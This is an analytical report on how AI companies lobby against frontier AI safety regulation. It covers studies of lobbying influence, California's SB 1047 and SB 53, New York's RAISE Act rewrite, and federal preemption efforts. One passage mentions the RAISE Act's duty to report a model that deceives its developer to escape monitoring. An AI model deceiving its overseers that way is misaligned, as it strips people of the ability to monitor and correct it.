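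Officials who want to regulate a frontier model need facts that its developer holds, such as test results, the contents of the training data and the abilities of unreleased systems. Several of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies exploit this advantage, usually by withholding information. One cited GPT-4, about which OpenAI disclosed less than about earlier models. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

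If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence, it might show up in the written comments that federal agencies invite on proposed rules. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for it in 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenter, controlling for comment length.

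Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organization. Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many as businesses did, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited at roughly eight times the business rate. Businesses mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues also found that 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55 percent of the citations commenters made to their own work. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, nine universities, ten businesses and six trade associations.

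AI companies therefore don't appear to capture regulators with information through public comments alone. But citations are an imperfect measure of information. A company can describe its own systems without citing anything, and it can show officials its most persuasive data in a private meeting.

Tran and colleagues also could not measure whether comments changed the rules, because many of the proposals never became rules. The earlier research they review is mixed. Some of it finds that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, but Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. He thinks agencies cite comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court.

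### Agenda-setting and the language of safety

A company may never need to defeat a bill if it helps decide which options officials consider. It can define the problem and offer a ready-made remedy, and busy officials may start from there. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned companies' voluntary safety policies as one such starting point. They also described companies telling policymakers that the United States must avoid regulation to win an AI race with China.

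Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for such arguments in 100 news articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 examples of what they consider corporate capture. Claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape were among the most common. News articles can show that such claims were widespread, but not that they persuaded anyone, and some officials may have believed them already.

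*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that safety research can itself help companies avoid oversight. Its main example is the evaluation, a test of whether a model has some dangerous ability. Companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises to add certain protections if a model passes a certain threshold. When legislators propose binding rules, the companies say the same science is too young to write into law. Governments then fund more research, often alongside the companies, while the voluntary arrangement continues.

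OpenAI called evaluation practices "nascent" in 2023. In its 2024 response to SB 1047, a California safety bill, Anthropic argued that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

Yew and Judge do not claim that evaluations are useless, and Anthropic's argument may well have been right. A law that required one particular test could be out of date within a year. That is a reason not to name the test in the law, but a much weaker reason to oppose a law that makes a company write a safety plan, follow it and let an outsider check. A company that says the science is too young could also say what would make it mature enough. If it never does, Yew and Judge's explanation becomes more plausible.

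### Former officials and the threat of spending

Companies hire former officials for both their knowledge and their connections. *The Market for Political Influence* cites 2012 research that tried to separate the two. It found that former officials who became lobbyists earned substantially more than other lobbyists, but this premium disappeared when the politicians they were connected to left office. Their knowledge of government would not have disappeared then, so clients were apparently paying for the connections.

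The prospect of a job in industry can also influence officials before they leave government. A staffer who hopes to work for an AI company may avoid offending one, even if nobody has asked her for anything. The people Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much this mattered in early 2024. Some expected it to matter more once AI rules existed, because companies would want to hire the people who had written them.

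The threat of election spending can also change policy. If a well-funded group announces that it will oppose candidates who support AI regulation, a legislator may drop a planned safety bill or remove its strictest provision to avoid millions of dollars in hostile advertising. The group will have spent nothing on her, and she will not appear in any lobbying or election report. In 2023 a16z said it would back candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said many elected officials took this to mean opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

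A threat to campaign against legislators will eventually stop working if nobody ever carries it out. This may help explain why Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI, in his race for Congress. One expensive campaign can influence dozens of legislators it doesn't target. But if the target wins, those legislators may learn that the threat is weaker than it looked.

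### How much lobbying changes outcomes

*Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (2008), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, is the best-known general study of lobbying in Washington. From 1999 to 2002, the team followed a random sample of 98 issues on which groups were lobbying the federal government. They counted 214 competing "sides" across these issues, conducted more than 300 interviews, and gathered data on the money, staff and members of more than 1,200 organizations.

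In the study behind *Lobbying and Policy Change*, groups with more resources were no more likely to be on the winning side. According to the publisher's summary of the book on Chicago Reference, 60 percent of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues explain in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* that most sides included both rich and poor groups. A wealthy trade association was often allied with a poor citizens' group, which supplied members and public legitimacy.

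The sample includes only issues that somebody was already lobbying on, so it misses proposals that nobody could afford to promote and any that legislators were too afraid to introduce. A Cato Institute review notes the team's own view that money gets groups into the policy debate, and that the concerns of the poor are absent from Congress's agenda. The data also predate *Citizens United* and the super PACs that followed it.

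In a 2014 study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 policy questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government made each proposed change within four years. The preferences of affluent people and the positions of major interest groups, especially business groups, helped predict whether it did. Once they accounted for these, the preferences of average citizens had almost no effect.

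Critics replied that average and affluent Americans usually want the same things. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. When they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. These results seriously weaken the claim that ordinary people have no influence, but they do less to weaken the finding about interest groups, whose positions Gilens and Page measured separately.

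Baumgartner's results and those of Gilens and Page may be compatible. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that the positions of a few entrenched groups affect policy, while total spending by each side largely cancels out. If so, which companies object to an AI bill may matter more than how much the whole industry spends.

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, tried to measure the effect of lobbying spending. She tracked 538 energy policies through Congress in 2007 and 2008, following each one from bill to bill because a policy could fail in one bill and become law in another, as a solar tax credit did when Congress added it to the bank bailout. Only 45 of the policies became law.

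On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points. A group with no rivals would have had to spend at least $3 million to change that chance by 1.2 points. But the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a group with a stake in it, so even a 1.2-point change would be worth about $6 million. Kang estimates that lobbying earned an average return of 137 to 152 percent. It can therefore be rational for companies to spend heavily on lobbying even though it usually doesn't change the outcome.

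These estimates depend on a model because lobbying reports don't divide spending by policy. Kang inferred the division by assuming that each group spends until another dollar would no longer pay for itself. Her model leaves out environmental groups. In a summary of the research, Kang says a ban on lobbying could still change policy a great deal, because lobbyists may influence which proposals Congress considers.

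Lobbying had a much larger estimated effect on the Waxman–Markey climate bill, which passed the House in 2009 and died in the Senate. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode used share prices to estimate how much each company stood to gain or lose from it. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* reports that lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing from 55 percent to 42 percent. The expected winners spent more than the expected losers, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, puts the expected cost to society at $60 billion.

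Thirteen percentage points is 260 times Kang's average. Different methods may explain some of the gap, but most of Kang's 538 policies also had little chance of being enacted, while Waxman–Markey was a major bill with roughly even odds and billions of dollars at stake. A frontier AI bill that came close to passing would be more like Waxman–Markey, so Kang's average would probably understate how much lobbying could affect it.

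### Why spending is a poor guide to influence

Companies lobby more when they are in trouble, so comparing their spending with their results can make lobbying look less effective than it is. Suppose a company spends $1 million in a quiet year and nothing bad happens. The next year Congress considers a bill that would badly hurt it, so it spends $10 million and gets the bill weakened but not stopped. The company did worse in the year it spent more, but it would have done even worse without the lobbying.

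The usual solution is to find something that changes a company's lobbying but has no other connection to the policy. Kang notes that such things are very hard to find, so she built a model instead.

Opposing sides also respond to each other. If chip companies spend more to loosen export controls, supporters of the controls have reason to spend more too, and policy may barely change. In Kang's estimates, competing lobbies cancelled only 20 percent of lobbying's direct effect, so rivalry can't be the main reason her average is so small.

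A group that likes the existing law can often win without doing much. Of Kang's 538 policies, 387 never reached the floor of either chamber. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) found that defenders of the status quo lobbied far less than the groups trying to change it. An AI company that wants no new federal rules starts with this advantage.

### Why business does better on quiet issues

Companies tend to get more of what they want when voters aren't paying attention, a pattern the political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls "quiet politics". When few voters follow an issue, a legislator who sides with a company risks little at the next election. Journalists also write less about the issue, so more of what she knows about it comes from lobbyists. Once voters care, siding with the company can lose her votes that its money may not win back.

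Leech and colleagues describe a long dispute between American banks and credit unions, which are nonprofit lenders owned by their members. The banks wanted tighter limits on who could join a credit union. They had plenty of money, many lobbyists and contacts in every congressional district, but they kept losing in Congress. This was partly because the public liked credit unions. As one banking lobbyist complained, "no one wants to tax mom and pop". Credit unions also had a federal agency devoted to keeping their industry healthy.

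Public concern about AI would influence some decisions more than others. Voters may follow a fight over whether Congress should regulate frontier models, but few will follow an agency's decision about how much computing power brings a model under the law. A company could lose the public argument and then recover much of what it lost by lobbying over the law's definitions. Public attention also gives companies a reason to spend more, and they can use advertising to change what voters worry about.

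### The case for listening to industry

Legislators who refused to talk to AI companies would write worse laws. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of several rules that identified the most advanced models by features such as the computing power used to train them. Developers then began to get large improvements from additional training after the main run, and many of the rules' thresholds would have missed the new models. People inside the companies were well placed to foresee this. Ball also lists safety tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility, such as watching for illicit uses of a model and making its safeguards harder to defeat.

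Technology companies have also seldom sought the kind of rule Stigler described. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, since the cost already keeps most competitors out. The best-known counterexample is from May 2023, when Sam Altman suggested to a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most capable models. By 2025 OpenAI was asking for relief from state laws instead.

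Dickinson instead concludes from capture theory that legislators should mostly rely on general laws against fraud, negligence and other harms, because he thinks large technology companies will shape any law written specially for AI. General laws have the advantage of not requiring a new AI agency that companies could lobby. But they mostly apply after someone has been harmed, so they are a poor defense against a catastrophe. And if companies mainly want weak rules or none, as most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared, declining to write AI-specific laws would give them much of what they want.

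Officials can't easily separate a company's expertise from its interests. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They gave Congress a mix of useful information and points that suited their employer. To tell the two apart, a legislator needs advisers who understand the technology and don't work for the company.

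## What happened to the state safety bills that companies opposed?

Industry opposition helped stop one major state bill on frontier AI and weaken two others. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, then signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, a year later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after its sponsors agreed to rewrite most of it. It is hard to say how much lobbying contributed to these outcomes, because both governors had their own reasons to want weaker laws.

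### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. Early versions would also have created a state agency for frontier models and let the attorney general sue a careless developer before any harm occurred. Wiener removed the agency and narrowed the power to sue in August 2024, after Anthropic and others asked for changes.

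OpenAI opposed the bill anyway. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that Sam Altman had told a Senate committee fifteen months earlier that regulation was "essential". Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to him that they were worried about California's "innovation economy".

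In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom mainly argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies to the largest models, so this objection can't have been decisive by itself. The objection is stronger against SB 1047, because people would expect more protection from its ban on unsafe releases than from SB 53's disclosure rules.

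AI Now attributes the veto to "immense pressure". The pressure was real, but California also depends on the technology industry for jobs and tax revenue, and a governor might share the congressional Democrats' worries without being lobbied.

### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In their June 2025 report, they favored transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener built much of SB 53 around these ideas. His drafts that summer would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and submit to outside audits.

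Industry lobbyists told Wiener that the early drafts constrained them too much, according to San Francisco Public Press (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, and many came to the state Capitol in the last weeks before the vote. Anthropic was the only major AI company to endorse the bill publicly. It also spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill, which may have been meant to strengthen it, weaken it or both.

Late amendments removed the audits, cut the fines, narrowed the whistleblower protections and relaxed the reporting rules. Under the amended bill, for example, a company has to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or injury. The state would want a warning as soon as the theft happens, because a thief who has the weights can strip out the safeguards and use the model to help build a weapon.

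The law took effect in January 2026. It makes developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue publish their safety plans, and it gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Wiener called his approach "light touch", and Newsom has called the law "a template for the nation".

Available records do not show who asked for which amendment. Wiener did not respond to the Public Press's request for records of his contacts with the industry, and legislative officials refused to release them under an exemption that protects lawmakers' correspondence. Lobbying is still a likely cause of the cuts, because the amendments came after the industry's complaints and dealt with the same provisions. The academics' report also gave Wiener no obvious reason to make those cuts himself, since it had called for more openness about incidents.

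### The campaign against New York's RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores says he showed an early draft to the AI companies it would affect and that some gave "very substantive" comments. He says venture capital firms in California declined to suggest edits and later became some of the bill's loudest opponents. The bill lost a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It then passed the state Senate almost unanimously on June 12, 2025.

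Opponents who had failed in the legislature turned to the governor. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) names NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, which a16z backs. They had plenty of time, because a New York governor can leave a bill unsigned until the end of the year. She can then negotiate "chapter amendments", in which she signs the bill and legislators promise to pass agreed changes in the next session. Her power to veto the bill gives her strong leverage in these negotiations.

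The American Innovators Network signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with New York lobbying firms in 2025, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. One contract promised "grassroots mobilization" through petitions and social media. The group also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads appeared more than six million times, and some of its Facebook ads gave readers a form letter to send to the governor. It also sent New Yorkers text messages opposing the RAISE Act.

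The group mainly argued that the act would burden startups as heavily as large companies. This argument was weak because the act covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. But it would have covered a few well-funded developers with little or no revenue. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI.

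Universities became involved through the AI Alliance, a coalition whose members include Meta and IBM as well as Cornell, New York University and Carnegie Mellon. The alliance called the bill "unworkable" in June, and in late November it began running ads on Meta's platforms saying the act would "stifle job growth". *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reported that the ads cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. Field asked nine of the member institutions whether they knew about the campaign, and none commented. Their membership lent the ads some academic respectability, but it doesn't show that any university approved them.

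These itemized sums total a little over $350,000. The sponsors' press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), says opponents spent "millions". That figure could be right if it includes spending on Alphabet's and Meta's own lobbyists and on ads that the super PAC Leading the Future ran against Bores, who was running for Congress.

Both sides raised money for Hochul's reelection campaign while the bill awaited her decision. The investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC, a local industry association, held fundraisers for her. Bores co-hosted one in October that raised nearly $250,000. Dayen reports in *The American Prospect* that some of his sources thought she had delayed to raise as much as she could from each side. Her spokesperson said that donations have "no impact on government decisions".

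### How the RAISE Act changed

In December 2025 Hochul sent the sponsors a proposal to replace the entire bill with text taken almost word for word from SB 53. Legislators won some provisions back in about ten days of bargaining. She signed the bill on December 19 and the agreed rewrite on March 27, 2026. The table compares the bill as it passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with her opening proposal and the final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

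| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's opening proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a risky model | Illegal if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | No ban |
| Incidents to report | Theft of weights, failed controls, unauthorized use and similar events that show an increased risk of critical harm | Events that have already caused harm | Mostly events that have already caused harm |
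| Time to report | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Main companies covered | Over $100 million spent on computing power for training | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New state office | None | None reported | An office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by developers |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

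The texts of the June bill and the final law confirm the reported 90 percent cut in penalties. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The June bill also let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to comply, which could have meant stopping a release. The final law's section on violations provides only for fines. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue still have to report serious incidents, but the violations section sets no penalty if they don't.

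The final law is stronger in some respects than press accounts of the rewrite suggest. Even when nobody has been hurt, companies must report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Public Press wrote that companies would have to report an incident only after it had led to deaths, injuries or enormous losses. Large developers must also give the new office regular confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A company that breaks its own published safety plan can be fined.

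Still, the company decides what its plan contains. The June bill would have banned releasing a model that was too dangerous, whatever the company's plan allowed. Under the final law, a large developer could test a model, publish a summary showing a serious risk and release the model anyway if its plan permitted that.

### Why Hochul rewrote it

Hochul wrote in her approval memo that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This explains some of the changes, since the June bill never defined an "unreasonable" risk and its list of safety incidents included any "unauthorized use" of a model that showed an increased risk of critical harm. It doesn't explain why the fine fell from $10 million to $1 million,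 or why a threshold based on computing costs was replaced with one based on revenue, because neither change made the bill much more specific.

Her other stated reason was to match California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes her as saying that the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". The aim of matching California accounts for nearly every cut, including the lower fines and the revenue threshold. Some evidence also suggests that she was not simply following the instructions of the local lobby, Tech:NYC. Sources who had seen her proposal told Issie Lapowsky of Transformer that it went further than Tech:NYC had been pushing for, and that the association had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's.

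The sponsors blame the industry. Gounardes says he felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations. Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* reports that Bores told *Rolling Stone* he took the super PAC's campaign against him as "a message to the governor". The group's first attack ad appeared in the same week as Hochul's proposal, probably too late to have inspired it. But news of the group's plans against Bores had come out in late November, and a governor facing reelection could have concluded that she might be targeted too. The sponsors also have an interest in this explanation, since it makes their concessions look forced.

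Hochul could have been both matching California and yielding to lobbyists. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported at the time that AI companies had been urging New York to move closer to SB 53, which already contained concessions that California legislators had made after companies complained. New York copied SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, including the rule that a company must report stolen weights only if someone dies or gets hurt. Gounardes had written his bill to avoid that gap. So lobbying in Sacramento probably weakened the New York law even if no ads, texts or donations influenced Hochul.

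She could have matched California's format and still kept the release ban or the larger fines. Gounardes says her office insisted on California's approach and "we could not get them to see our point of view". The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether she refused out of conviction, concern for the state's technology industry or fear of a super PAC.

### Stopped, narrowed or delayed

Opponents stopped only SB 1047 outright, and California passed a weaker law a year later. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked Governor Hochul to veto New York's bill, but she did not. In both states, the industry did get provisions removed that would have let someone outside the company act before a disaster. Disclosure rules mostly survived. A forecaster who asks only whether a state will pass "an AI safety law" will therefore miss most of what lobbying can change.

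The companies also got a delay, which was a smaller gain. The June version of the RAISE Act would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. The rewrite postponed that to January 1, 2027, and developers will have released many new models in those nine months.

Public support for the RAISE Act did not protect its details. In polls, 84 percent of New Yorkers backed the bill, and 73 of the 79 letters legislators received were in favor, which may help explain why Hochul signed it at all. But few voters would notice a change from "safety incident" to "critical safety incident". This fits Culpepper's argument that business does best on questions the public isn't following.

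Three bills are a small sample, all from states that Democrats control. The next state law is also evidence in the other direction. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, which takes effect in 2027 and requires yearly audits by an independent third party. Legislators had dropped that kind of rule in both California and New York. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Carson, 2026).

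Illinois's law suggests that a weak law can make a stronger one easier to pass. California and New York already required companies to publish safety plans, so an Illinois legislator could propose checking whether companies followed them, which is a smaller step than introducing the first rules. Support from a frontier company must have helped too. But Illinois did not restore the ban on unsafe releases, so its law is not evidence that a state can pass a rule that would stop a launch.

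Federal action could still undo these laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. In *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues thought a suit against New York was likely. Even so, the state opened its registration portal for large developers in November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

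The new office can also write rules, and the law specifically allows it to consider further reporting and publication requirements. For example, it could ask companies for more information about a serious incident without another bill. But bringing back the release ban or raising the fines would take a new law and a governor willing to sign it. Companies that lobbied Hochul over the statute now have reason to lobby her financial regulator over the rules.

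## What has lobbying achieved in Washington?

The AI industry's biggest request in Washington has been a federal law that blocks state AI laws, and Congress has refused to pass one. Companies have done better with the White House, which has pressed states to drop their laws and mostly asked developers for voluntary promises.

### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The provision offered no federal rules in their place. The Senate can pass this kind of budget bill with a simple majority, so the provision's supporters would not need Democratic votes. But Senate rules require everything in such a bill to concern federal money. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband grants.

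The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to keep the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly that a ten-year ban was too blunt. Opposition from Republicans mattered more. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the moratorium, and 40 state attorneys general from both parties also objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that exempted some laws on child safety and artists' likenesses, but she abandoned the deal a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

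Senators opposed the provision less strongly than that vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus were against it, so four Republicans were enough to defeat it. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, its remaining supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it. Some of the 99 would have voted for a different version.

It was still a serious defeat, because the companies had the House leadership and the relevant Senate chairman on their side. They lost to governors and attorneys general who wanted to keep their own powers, and to groups that wanted to protect children and musicians. Few of these opponents were mainly worried about frontier AI. A narrower ban that exempted laws protecting children and artists would have had fewer opponents, and later proposals have moved in that direction.

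By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the defense bill that Congress passes every year, but congressional leaders left it out.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump then acted alone. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consider whether existing federal rules could override state ones.

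Only Congress or a court can override a state law, so the executive order's force depends on lawsuits the government might lose and on withholding money a state might decide to do without. The order may have discouraged some legislators from introducing bills, though that would be hard to detect. It did not stop Illinois from enacting its audit law seven months later, or New York from opening its registration portal for developers.

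The order also directed White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state laws, except those on child safety. This exemption addressed one of the main objections to the moratorium. The White House (2026) has since published a *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, but it is a nonbinding proposal to Congress.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with two other Republicans and two other Democrats, released a 269-page bipartisan draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In return for preempting state laws, the draft offered states federal duties that it would impose on frontier developers.

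The draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI. According to Roll Call, a document from Trahan's office said that the draft would displace a California law requiring developers to summarize their training data, and part of another on content watermarks. It said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. The draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the language could preempt all three states' safety laws.

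In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Twice a year, these auditors would have checked whether the developer was obeying the law and whether its safety plan was good enough, ArcaMax reported. The second check matters more because a company could fully comply with a weak plan.

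Many companies and Trump administration officials had wanted federal preemption of state AI laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter". House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group had begun running ads in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

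In July, the sponsors introduced a revised version of the frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act. It differs from the June draft in several ways that lobbyists on both sides would have cared about.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | New state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk |
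| Duration | Three years | No end date in the sponsors' summary |
| Who must hire a licensed auditor | Companies with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| How often that auditor reviews the company | Twice a year | Continuing assessment |
| Who licenses auditors | CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce |

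Opponents of preemption got a narrower clause, though it may last longer. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the July clause spares general laws, laws protecting minors and rules on how people use AI. The largest developers would face continuing review instead of two checks a year. Some smaller developers would no longer need licensed auditors, because the July threshold of $5 billion over three years averages about $1.7 billion a year, more than three times the June threshold. Many of them would still need an ordinary yearly audit of whether they follow their own plans.

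The July text on the website of Trahan's office also protects the licensed auditors. If a model they have reviewed causes a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence of it. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But auditors who can't be sued for carelessness have less reason to be strict with the clients who pay them. Most of the pressure to be strict would have to come from the under secretary's power to revoke their licenses.

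The public record doesn't support dividing credit for all the changes between the companies and the safety groups, because the sponsors also heard from other legislators during the seven weeks of comment. The preemption clause shrank, but Rep. Obernolte's office still described the July bill as a way to prevent a "patchwork of state regulations", which was the industry's main argument for preemption. By December the sponsors had revised the bill again and dropped preemption of stronger state laws. No committee had sent it to the House floor.

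### Did the 2025 AI Action Plan follow the industry's requests?

In July 2025 the White House published its plan for federal AI policy, the *2025 AI Action Plan*, after inviting public comments. Several companies had submitted detailed requests that March. The table compares some of these requests with the plan.

| Subject | What companies asked for | What the plan contained |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | OpenAI and Google wanted relief from them | Agencies should steer AI funding away from states with burdensome rules |
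| Copyright | OpenAI and Google wanted freedom to train on copyrighted work | Nothing |
| Chip exports | Anthropic wanted tighter controls; Google wanted controls that spared American cloud companies | Stronger enforcement, possible location checks on chips, and a push to sell American AI to allies |
| Safety testing | Anthropic wanted the government to test models for national security risks | A role for CAISI in such testing |
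| Open models | Meta wanted support for open release | Support for open models |

The White House's AI Action Plan overlaps a good deal with the AI companies' requests. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm summary, lists export controls and national security screening among the plan's essential tools, which is close to what Anthropic had asked for.

But Trump had set the direction before the companies wrote to him. In January 2025 he signed the order that commissioned the plan, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Companies could guess from its title which requests would be welcome. OpenAI presented relief from state laws as a way to stay ahead of China, an argument that suited the administration. The match between the companies' requests and the plan may therefore reflect their adapting to the government as much as their influence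 on it.

Officials adopted a testing policy very similar to the one Anthropic had proposed, but less than a year later the Pentagon declared the company a security risk. Agreement on one policy evidently did not mean that Anthropic had much influence over the administration.

The plan did not address copyright, but Trump said while presenting it that AI developers could not be expected to pay for every article their models learn from. Leaving the subject to the courts may have suited the companies well enough. The plan also put no binding safety duties on developers. For companies that wanted to avoid such duties, that omission could have been worth more than anything they asked for.

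The evidence of influence would be stronger if an official changed position after meeting a company, or if drafters removed a provision after companies complained about it. An episode in 2026 comes closer to this.

### Government vetting of new models

On May 5, 2026 the administration announced that several leading developers had agreed to give CAISI access to their frontier models before release. On June 2 Trump signed an order creating a wider system of voluntary review. The consultancy EY reports that the administration had shelved an earlier draft after White House officials and industry raised concerns about its effect on innovation.

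The companies objected before the retreat, which is fairly good evidence that they affected the outcome, but it doesn't separate their influence from that of officials who raised the same concerns. The Revolving Door Project's finding that OpenAI helped shape the final order is further evidence of company influence.

*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the White House reviewed the framework's details with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4. If a company submits a model for the 30-day testing before release, the government promises to keep its information confidential and protect its intellectual property. Testers could find a dangerous ability before the public gets the model, but a developer that is behind schedule or expects bad results can decline to take part.

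### The "Super Intelligence" accord

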